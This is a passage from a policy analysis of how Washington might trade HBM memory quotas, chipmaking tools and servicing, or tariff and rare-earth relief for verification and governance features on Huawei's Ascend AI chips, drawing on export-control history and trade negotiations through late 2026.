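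Substitution is harder to prevent. Huawei could put every imported stack into a chip with governance features and use its Chinese HBM for military chips without them. This would break no rule about the imported memory, but the imports would still free Chinese memory for the chips that Washington most wants to check. To prevent this, the terms would have to cover a share of all the Ascends that Huawei makes, including those with Chinese memory and the 950PRs with no HBM. Beijing would see that as a much larger concession, and inspectors would need access to every Ascend packaging line.

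### An offer that loses value

Of the five tests for an offer, HBM currently scores highest on value to Beijing. According to TrendForce, the price of a 910C board has risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000. At that price, the 400,000 extra chips that an HBM2E quota would allow would sell for about 44 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. At $15 a gigabyte, a figure that Epoch AI calls very conservative, the memory in them would cost about $1 billion.

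HBM imports would do little harm to CXMT for now. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Ordinary DRAM earns the company more, and a wafer used for it yields more than three times as much memory as one used for HBM. CXMT does not mention HBM in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Beijing may push CXMT to make more HBM anyway, because China's AI industry needs it. Beijing would then have more reason to protect CXMT's HBM sales from imports.

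Relaxing the controls will be worth less to China as it makes more of its own HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be using about 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. On Epoch AI's figures, a quota of 4 million HBM3 stacks would give Huawei more than three times as much computing power as chips with Chinese HBM could in 2026, but only about 40% as much in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s a year, and the same quota would add 2–3% to that.

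This decline is a problem because the features aren't ready. Secure signing might require new chips and take one to three years, so Huawei would want the memory most before it could offer the features in return. Washington could begin with a small quota in exchange for things Huawei could do immediately, such as declaring its existing Ascend chips and admitting inspectors to packaging plants. It could then increase the quota when chips with the features appeared. If Washington delivered no memory until 2029, Beijing might no longer want it.

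The bargain would also weaken over time even if both sides kept it, because by around 2030 Beijing might no longer need the shipments. Access to HBM could sustain an agreement for perhaps three or four years, after which Washington would need to offer something else.

Relaxing the controls on HBM would be easier to reverse than relaxing those on machinery, but Washington could not recall the chips that Huawei had already made, and some of the benefits would last longer than the chips. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia's software improved because demanding customers kept finding faults in it. With several hundred thousand more Ascends in use, Huawei would get more of this help from its own customers, and it would keep the improved software after the memory shipments stopped.

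The offer's greatest weakness is that a future president could cancel the licences, and the memory shortage would give American companies a reason to ask for that. Nvidia usually favours looser controls on its own sales to China, but it would have little reason to defend a policy that sent scarce memory to its main Chinese competitor.

### The case against any relaxation

SemiAnalysis opposes letting any HBM into China. It argues that the controls have kept Huawei's output low by limiting its supply of memory. Without them, it says, Chinese companies would already be running advanced models on Ascend chips at scale and would be better placed to export the chips. It also expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington allows, so foreign memory would only help Huawei until Chinese production catches up.

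A small percentage of Nvidia's output can still be a lot of computing power. The 400,000 extra 910Cs from an HBM2E quota, working together at 40% of their peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs of that size to the American government. If the Chinese military could use those chips, the fact that American companies had seventy times as many would do little to reassure the American government.

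A quota of 4 million stacks is much smaller than the relaxation SemiAnalysis feared. It is a tenth of what Huawei would need for 5 million 910Cs. Epoch AI also calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Not every extra chip could easily be used for frontier training, either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

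SemiAnalysis is probably right that selling memory to China would not slow its drive to make its own. But refusing to sell won't stop that drive either, and as China succeeds, Washington will be able to get less in exchange for allowing sales. Smugglers now bring some foreign HBM to Huawei, and Washington gets no information in return.

The reply holds only if the features are worth having. If Huawei put them only on chips for ordinary cloud customers, the United States would give up scarce memory and learn only about the data centres that worry it least. A quota of 2 million stacks, tied to a count of all Ascend production, would be easier to defend. It would add the equivalent of less than 1% of Nvidia's output and give American officials their first reliable figure for how many accelerators China makes.

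## Could chipmaking tools be part of an offer?

Chipmaking tools would fit Beijing's policy of self-reliance much better than foreign memory would, because Chinese factories could use them to make more memory and logic dies themselves. Foreign memory would let Huawei finish more chips, but only for a few years. Tools are also harder for Washington to offer, because the most important ones come from the Netherlands and Japan, and nobody can take a machine back once it is running in China.

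### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest repeating line it can print in one exposure has a width of roughly

d = k × λ ÷ A

where λ is the wavelength of the light, A measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the factory's process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises A to 1.35. With k at 0.3, their finest line is about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Their A is only 0.33, but their finest line is still about 12 nanometres wide.

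SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints the densest layers of a chip in several passes. It can split a pattern between two masks and print the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. Or it can print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and etch away the original lines, leaving two lines of film for each line printed. SMIC has used such methods to reach about half the transistor density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses.

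Each extra pass takes up scanner time and adds a chance of ruining the chip. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders can only guess at the loss. Suppose a chip has ten layers that EUV could print in one pass each but DUV would need four passes each to print, for a total of 30 extra passes. If 99% of chips survive each extra pass, 74% survive all 30, and if 98% survive each one, 55% survive them all.

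Repeated patterning also requires more deposition, etching and metrology. Deposition tools lay down the films, etching tools cut the pattern into them, and metrology tools measure whether each pass lines up with the one before. A factory short of any of these tools can't use its scanners fully. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though Chinese companies would struggle to build enough of them quickly. China depends on foreign suppliers most for lithography.

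### Who would have to agree

China has bought most of its immersion machines from ASML and some from Japan's Nikon, according to Digital Today. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each run their own export controls, according to TrendForce. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship EUV machines to China, and in 2023 it decided to restrict the more advanced immersion machines too. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* attributes that decision to American pressure, which even brought support for Ukraine into the negotiations. The Dutch later extended their licensing to two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, and China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied", the South China Morning Post reported. Japan has controlled exports of 23 categories of equipment since July 2023, including etching, deposition and inspection tools.

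The three governments differ most over servicing. American rules bar KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing tools in China's advanced factories. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service tools there, including models they can no longer sell to those factories. Washington was urging the Dutch to stop this in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that a senior Commerce Department official threatened in June 2025 to act alone if allies did not cooperate.

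Members of Congress have since put the threat into a bill, the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines and certain etching tools to anywhere in China, for older chips as well as advanced ones. It would also restrict servicing at every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese companies, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). Allies would have 150 days to match these rules. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies, on the grounds that the machines contain American technology.

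The Act now looks likely to pass. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and related measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed. By then, negotiators had softened the servicing rule so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned outright.

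The Dutch don't want Washington to make this decision for them. Their trade minister lobbied against the bill in Washington in June, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026). The quarrel hasn't stopped the two governments cooperating, since the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip alliance, that same month. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are also at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and will provide about 20% in 2026, according to The Next Web.

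These interests suggest that The Hague would readily let ASML sell more to China, but it might be much less willing to stop the sales again if Beijing broke its word. Stopping them would cost a Dutch company revenue because of an American complaint about Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk recalls that in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington dropped the sanctions within months. So the three governments would have to agree before the first delivery on what counts as a breach and who decides.

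Washington controls American tools and could let KLA resume servicing its metrology tools at SMIC without asking any ally. But the MATCH Act would remove that option too, because it would make the existing American controls permanent unless Congress changed them. ChinaTalk sees this as an advantage, since American negotiators could tell their Chinese counterparts that the matter was out of their hands, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to trade tools for governance features. Congress could add a waiver that took effect once the president certified that China was putting the features in its chips. It did much the same with reactor exports in 1985, and that certification took twelve years.

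The softened servicing rule would have the opposite effect. Washington can't offer Beijing ASML's servicing now, because China already gets it. If the servicing needed American permission, Washington could offer to grant it for a few months at a time.

### Four possible offers

Washington and its allies could offer new immersion machines, servicing and parts for old ones, tools for older kinds of chip, or EUV machines.

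| Offer | Capacity it would add | How long the benefit would last | Could the suppliers withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New immersion DUV machines | Large, if memory and other tools kept pace | Perhaps 20 years, with parts | Only future deliveries and servicing |
| Servicing and parts | None beyond today's, but it protects today's | As long as it continues | Yes, within days |
| Tools for older chips, without immersion DUV | Little for AI accelerators | Perhaps 20 years, with parts | Only future deliveries and servicing |
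| EUV machines | Potentially very large, after years of preparation | Perhaps 20 years, with parts | Only future deliveries and servicing |

#### New DUV machines

Using assumed figures, one immersion machine could add roughly 360,000 working Ascend 910Cs a year. If it made 100,000 exposures a month, about half of what a fast machine could do without stopping, and each wafer of Ascend dies needed 40 exposures, it could handle 2,500 wafers a month. At 30 good dies per wafer, that would be 900,000 dies a year, enough for 450,000 910Cs, which use two each. The estimate assumes that 80% of those would work after packaging.

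Huawei couldn't build most of those chips today because they would need 3.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly twice what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. Some of the dies could go into the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM, and SMIC has other customers waiting. But until the memory shortage eases, an extra scanner at SMIC would be worth far less to Huawei than its capacity suggests.

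Beijing might prefer to put the machine in one of CXMT's factories, since advanced memory needs immersion lithography too. That would be bad for Washington, because the machine would help China make its own HBM for decades and so weaken the best inducement Washington has now, in exchange for features that Huawei could drop from its next chip.

#### Tools for older chips

This offer is less safe than it sounds. Cars and washing machines don't need 7-nanometre chips, but a factory that buys an immersion machine to make 28-nanometre chips in single passes can also use it to make much denser chips in several passes. That is why the Dutch controls extended to the older 1980i, and why the MATCH Act would ban immersion machines whatever the buyer planned to make.

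Washington could limit the offer to simpler machines without immersion, which are much less useful for the densest layers of an AI chip. But Chinese factories can already buy most of these machines, so the offer would be worth little unless it also covered American tools or lifted restrictions on specific companies. The offer might still appeal to Chinese carmakers and their suppliers, who have no particular interest in Huawei's security circuits.

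#### EUV machines

EUV machines would be the most valuable offer to Beijing and the biggest concession for Washington. They could let SMIC print its densest layers in one pass and eventually match the density of TSMC's process. Factories usually need years to bring a new EUV machine into high-volume production. During that time SMIC would depend heavily on ASML's engineers, so losing their support would hurt it. But Chinese toolmakers would also have a complete working example of the machine they most want to copy.

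No American administration is likely to offer China EUV machines in exchange for governance features alone, and the Dutch government has never allowed their sale to China. The machines would also be hard to trade gradually, because the first one would transfer most of the secrets.

### How far the machines depend on their makers

The value of the servicing offer depends on how much China needs the help, and experts disagree about that. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate tools and swap parts. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk think the tools would all stop working within a year if those staff left and the parts stopped coming.

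ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. Most of the engineers are Chinese and live in China, and Chinese factories could hire them at higher salaries the day after ASML withdrew. Parts would be harder to replace. DUV machines periodically need new lasers, which usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised dealers sell copies of many other parts.

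American toolmakers have been restricted from servicing China's advanced factories for about four years, yet SMIC has kept making advanced chips and taken on more of Huawei's orders. This is fairly strong evidence that Chinese factories can keep foreign etching and deposition tools running, or replace them. The evidence is weaker for lithography, because no Chinese company makes a scanner that could replace ASML's. A servicing ban would probably reduce SMIC's output over a year or two, as machines drifted out of alignment and waited longer for parts, without stopping it.

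Carrying out the threat would also have a downside. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that China has about 350 immersion machines in operation, worth more than $25 billion. If ASML withdrew, Chinese toolmakers would be free to service the machines and study them part by part. They could also collect the machines' operating data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the factories can't see. The engineer thinks this would be an irreversible disaster for Washington.

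The warning seems too strong in one respect, since China could have taken a machine apart at any time and lost only one out of 350. The running data are a better argument, because dismantling one machine wouldn't provide them. If the argument is right, Washington could cut off servicing only once, because Beijing would suffer for a while and then need ASML less. American officials would therefore hesitate to do it over a minor breach, and Beijing would know that.

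A partial cut would be easier to use. ASML could stop work at one factory, or delay one kind of part, and resume when Beijing had corrected the breach. The supplier could also send a new part only in return for the worn one. Without a rule like this, Chinese factories would stockpile several years' worth of parts, as Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the controls on it took effect.

Servicing might also help with verification. A scanner's logs record how many wafers it has exposed, and a factory needs many more exposures for advanced chips than for simple ones. Inspectors who could see a monthly total for each machine at SMIC would have a rough check on how many Ascend chips Huawei was making, including any it hadn't declared. But SMIC would be revealing commercial secrets about all its customers. ASML would also not want Chinese factories to see its engineers as informants, so the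 reports would need to come from the factory under an agreed procedure.

### China's own machines

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to deny China tools that it cannot build itself (Office of Sen. Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). For lithography, that list is getting shorter, though slowly. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines this summer, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Huawei is funding the companies that build such machines and pushing SMIC to use them. But this domestic supply is hardly secure. The flagship model still relies on lenses from Germany's Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Financial Times report.

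Production is also tiny. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts it at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. At that rate, China would need 70 years to replace the 350 it already has. Even if output doubled every year from five in 2026, it would total only 155 by the end of 2030.

*Lithography War*, written by an engineer, doubts that Chinese machines will be good enough by 2030. It points out that Nikon still can't sell its immersion machines to advanced factories, even though they are as good as ASML's. One weakness in the comparison is that TSMC can buy from ASML instead, while SMIC may soon have only Chinese toolmakers to buy from. In that position, a Chinese factory would put up with a slower machine and help its maker fix the faults.

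EUV is further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. James found last August that the prototype had still not produced any. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing the technology.

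That month a Shanghai start-up also showed a 15-watt EUV light source, with a claimed 90% of it made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more. All else equal, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt one to expose a wafer. The mirrors and the stage that moves the wafer are separate engineering problems, and a weakness in the source, mirrors or stage can make the whole machine unfit for factory use.

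Chipmaking tools are losing value as an inducement at different speeds. Foreign etching and deposition tools have already lost much of theirs. Immersion lithography machines and their parts will probably still be worth a lot to Beijing in 2030, when HBM probably won't be. EUV machines will probably stay valuable even longer.

Selling the machines could itself slow the decline. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, but the mechanism is plausible, since Chinese factories with access to ASML's machines have less reason to struggle with local ones. *Lithography War* recommends allowing some immersion exports so that Chinese start-ups never get a foothold. But officials in Beijing can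 read these arguments too, and the more openly Americans defend tool sales as a way to hold back Chinese toolmakers, the less Beijing will want to concede in exchange for them.

### Would Beijing trust the supply?

Beijing has little reason to rely on a promise of tools. The Dutch restricted the best immersion machines in 2023, then older models that Chinese factories had continued to buy, and now Congress may end sales of all of them. Each change applied to companies that had planned their factories around the earlier rules. Chinese officials would see any agreement that left SMIC dependent on monthly deliveries of parts as an invitation to tighten the rules again.

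A Dutch promise might be a little more credible than an American one, because the Dutch government has publicly resisted the latest restrictions. But it gave way in 2023, and Washington could overrule it under the MATCH Act. Beijing would want both governments to sign, along with Japan's if the offer covered Japanese tools. It would probably also ask for some machines in advance as insurance against a later cut-off, a request the Americans should resist. Leasing the machines rather than selling them wouldn't help, because ASML could not realistically repossess one from a factory that had stopped cooperating.

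ASML already services its machines in China, and China has conceded nothing in return. If the MATCH Act passes and Washington then offers to permit that servicing in exchange for governance features, Chinese officials will call it coercion, with some justification. They might still accept if SMIC's machines were starting to fail, but they would also put more money into Chinese lasers, lenses and scanners so that they never had to accept such terms again.

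Of the four offers, only servicing and parts for existing machines could support a bargain for long. They add no new capacity, and the suppliers could cut them off quickly. But their value to Beijing is uncertain, and close to nothing before the Act takes effect. The offer could later include a small number of new DUV machines, added one at a time, if Huawei had shipped chips with the features and inspectors had confirmed that the features worked.

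## Could the bargain be tied to rare earths and tariffs?

If Washington cancelled an offer of memory or servicing, Beijing could retaliate within the bargain only by switching off the features. It could retaliate much more forcefully by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Since 2025 the two governments have traded restrictions on these metals for changes to tariffs and American technology controls. A wider trade deal might therefore help persuade China to build governance features, or at least give Washington more to lose by breaking its promises.

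### How chips entered the trade talks

In April 2025 the Trump administration steeply raised tariffs on Chinese goods and told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. That month, China also began requiring licences to export several rare earths. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), the disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. The two sides cut their tariffs in Geneva in May and tried to settle the rare-earth dispute in London in June. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences for the H20.

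Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had made the H20 part of its deal on rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the chip had been a bargaining counter in the Geneva and London talks. Earlier administrations had usually insisted that they would not negotiate over security controls. But Washington gave up only the three-month-old H20 restriction and kept its older controls. In August it added the 15% revenue-share arrangement with Nvidia and AMD.

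The next round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department's affiliates rule took effect. It extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies, such as Huawei and SMIC, to any business at least half owned by such companies. On 9 October China announced far broader rare-earth controls. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence to export some goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Beijing would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the following day.

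Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls worldwide and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It would also suspend its retaliatory tariffs, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and pause its measures against Chinese shipping.

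The list of American actions doesn't mention licences for AI chips, but it does include a technology control, the affiliates rule, which determines which Chinese companies can buy American chips and tools. The rule had been in force for only six weeks, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), and China's October controls were three weeks old when the leaders met. The two sides had mainly traded relief from their latest restrictions on each other.

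### Licences for money

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. This relaxed chip controls more than the H20 reversal or any other step so far, because Washington had barred sales of chips this powerful since 2022. No public account mentions a Chinese promise in return, and Beijing went on to limit the imports itself, so the United States gained revenue but no change in Chinese policy.

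American law makes such payments awkward. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo rather than the services they used. A 15% share of Nvidia's revenue has the same defect. In January 2026 the administration got around these restrictions for the H200 by putting a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, which makes the payment formally an import duty. Nvidia had little reason to sue over either arrangement because it wanted the sales.

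A bargain over governance features would be easier to defend legally. The fee ban does not stop the Commerce Department from attaching other conditions to a licence, and its exception for high-bandwidth memory already requires sellers to count stacks. Officials could also argue that a licence granted in return for inspections serves national security, which would be hard to argue for one granted in return for soybean purchases.

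Washington can also no longer offer China relief from the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, because courts struck them down. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China is watching for replacements under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Section 301 requires an investigation first, so new tariffs would take longer to impose than the old ones did.

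### The summits of 2026 and what is in force now

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods", an initial Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. China also agreed to "address" shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Six months earlier, the White House had described the general licences as the de facto removal of China's mineral controls, so either the licences had not worked as promised or American buyers were still getting less than they wanted. China's commerce ministry also said that both sides would cut some tariffs, but the White House fact sheet did not mention tariffs, as Fortune (2026) noted.

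China and the United States worked out the tariff cuts around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September. Each would reduce duties on about $30 billion of the other's goods, and about 90% of the products would get the normal rates that World Trade Organization members charge each other. The cuts are to start at the same time, once each government completes its legal procedures, according to Global Times' *China, US agree tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of imports* (2026). AsiaOne's *China, US agree tariff cuts on $76b of goods* (2026) reports that the goods range from American corn and cosmetics to Chinese household appliances and toys. But the biggest announcement of the visit was a two-month extension of the truce.

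On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Washington issued its new rule on chips and remote computing. China's foreign ministry said the rule went against the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was still unresolved after the meeting. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship.

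| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth licensing of April 2025 | In force, eased by general licences |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
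| China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force |
| China's additional tariffs on American goods | 10% in force; a further 24% suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | Agreed but not in effect |
| H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Allowed under licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| American chip rule of November 2026 | In force |

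### How a wider deal could help

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. It can create a deal where none existed if each side cares more about a different subject. These numbers are invented:

| Subject | Gain to China | Gain to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Governance features on Ascend chips | −4 | +5 |
| Lower tariffs and permanent repeal of the affiliates rule | +6 | −3 |
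| Both together | +2 | +2 |

China would refuse the first item on its own, and the United States would refuse the second on its own, but a deal that combines them would leave both sides better off than no deal.

However, Washington would have to offer something new. China already suspended its own October controls in exchange for the suspension of the affiliates rule, and it would not make another concession for the same thing. Permanent repeal of the rule would be new, as would deeper tariff cuts. If the cuts agreed in September averaged 10 percentage points, they would save Chinese exporters and American importers a combined $3 billion or so a year in duty on Chinese goods. The 400,000 extra Ascends from a modest memory quota might sell for about $6 billion. Comparing savings with revenue is imprecise, but a somewhat larger tariff package could plausibly matter to Beijing as much as the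 memory would.

Tariff relief would mostly benefit companies that have nothing to do with AI. Toy makers, for example, would gain while Huawei paid for the redesign, so Beijing would have to order Huawei to comply or compensate it. But the wider spread of benefits would also give the deal more defenders, because American farmers and Chinese exporters would lose money if it collapsed and would lobby to keep it. Memory licences for Huawei would have less of this protection, since few American voters would notice if a president cancelled them.

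Rare earths could make American promises more credible. If a future president stopped the memory shipments without cause, China could restrict the metals again, and American factories would be affected within weeks. This threat raises F, the future benefits that the United States would lose by cheating. It addresses Beijing's fear of an American reversal better than anything in the memory or tools offers. The threat would weaken as other suppliers opened mines and refineries. Washington signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the same trip as the Busan truce, but new refineries take years to build.

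The same threat would protect China if China were the one cheating. If some Huawei data centres stopped sending location reports, Washington would want to withdraw a benefit, but it would have to consider whether American carmakers might lose their magnets. That would lower p, the chance that the United States notices a breach and acts on it. The events of 2025 suggest this risk is real. Jeff Moon, a former American trade official quoted in the Associated Press's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026), argues that Trump eased up on China because it had cut off critical minerals.

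### How one quarrel could undo the rest

A deal that covers more subjects has more ways to fail. Suppose a deal covers four subjects, and each has a 10% chance per year of causing a dispute serious enough to end the whole deal. The deal would have a 66% chance of surviving one year and a 12% chance of surviving five. A deal on one subject with the same 10% risk would have a 59% chance of surviving five years.

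The autumn of 2025 showed how quickly a dispute can spread. An American rule about company ownership led within two weeks to a Chinese threat to the world's supply of magnets and an American threat of 100% tariffs, though China may have prepared its controls beforehand and used the rule as an occasion to announce them. A dispute over Taiwan could spread in the same way. Trump paused a $14 billion arms sale to the island after his May visit to Beijing, and if he or a successor let it go ahead, China might respond by suspending whatever Washington valued most. In 1992 China apparently responded to an American sale of fighter jets to Taiwan by delivering missiles to Pakistan.

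Events in November 2026 are evidence that a dispute in one area need not spread to others. The new chip rule was a more direct attack on Chinese AI companies than the affiliates rule had been, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet eight days after the rule appeared, the ministry extended for two months its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility.

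Beijing may simply have been waiting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials blame divisions inside the administration for the latest curbs and therefore want to preserve their relationship with Trump, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The rule also exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). This left some large Chinese companies less exposed. It will be clearer after 10 January whether the truce has kept the dispute from escalating.

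### Short truces and slow chips

Governance features fit badly into negotiations on this timetable. Huawei might need one to three years to build secure signing into a chip, and the chip might then stay in use for another three. The Busan truce lasted one year, and its extension lasts two months. If Huawei started now and took two years, its first chips with the features would appear in December 2028, a month before a new American president takes office. China would already have paid for the redesign but would depend on the new president for most of the reward.

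Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". That could worry a Chinese official planning a chip for 2029 more than it reassures them, because Trump's term ends in January of that year.

As with a memory quota, Huawei could start by declaring its existing Ascend chips. Before each later extension of the truce, it could take another step, such as publishing a design for the security circuit or letting inspectors examine test chips. The United States would renew the tariff relief and the suspension of the affiliates rule after each step. If the truce collapsed after a year, China would have lost some secrecy and engineering time but would not yet have built the features into a whole generation of chips.

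The later steps would need more protection. The agreement could keep its chip terms in force for a year after any lapse in the trade truce and bar either side from suspending them over tariffs or Taiwan. No court could enforce this, but it would help to settle in advance which kinds of retaliation counted as a breach. The chip terms would also need their own negotiators, because the Board of Trade covers only non-sensitive goods. The AI dialogue that the two governments have announced is a more natural place to negotiate these terms.

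### Should Washington trade security controls at all?

Many Americans think the bargain shouldn't be tied to rare earths and tariffs. In 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, criticised the 15% arrangement. Krishnamoorthi said it signalled to China and to allies that American security principles were negotiable for a fee. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined other former officials in asking the administration to reverse its decision on the H20. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. SemiAnalysis makes a narrower case against supplying memory.

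Others have defended the sales, for different reasons. Lutnick and Bessent presented the H20 as something Washington had traded. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has warned that chip controls reduce the revenue American companies spend on research. Open support in Congress is harder to find, but Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the 2025 defence bill was the wrong place for a measure giving American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

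If Sacks and Huang are right that selling the chips already serves American interests, chip sales would be a poor inducement. Washington would have no reason to hold the chips back until China agreed to something, and Beijing would have no reason to make concessions to get them. Lutnick and Bessent's version makes more sense as a basis for bargaining, because it treats a control as a burden that the United States accepts and can trade away.

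The opponents' best point is that linking these issues encourages further restrictions. China restricted rare earths in April 2025 and regained access to the H20, then restricted them more widely in October and got the affiliates rule suspended. Each success gives it a reason to try again. Washington has a similar incentive to invent controls that it can later give up. Reuters observes that Trump often takes or threatens punitive action on technology before meetings with Xi. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese experts urging Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. Allies also notice, and Dutch officials would find it harder to justify ASML's lost sales if the United States were trading its own controls for farm purchases.

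These objections are weaker if Washington gets governance features in return, rather than soybean purchases or a share of Nvidia's revenue, because it would be trading one security measure for another. Moolenaar or Amodei could consistently oppose the H200 sales and still support a small concession in exchange for information on how many accelerators China had and where they were. The concession would have to be worth less to the Chinese military than the information was to the United States, and the two governments would be unlikely to agree on how to measure either.

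### What the record does to each side's promises

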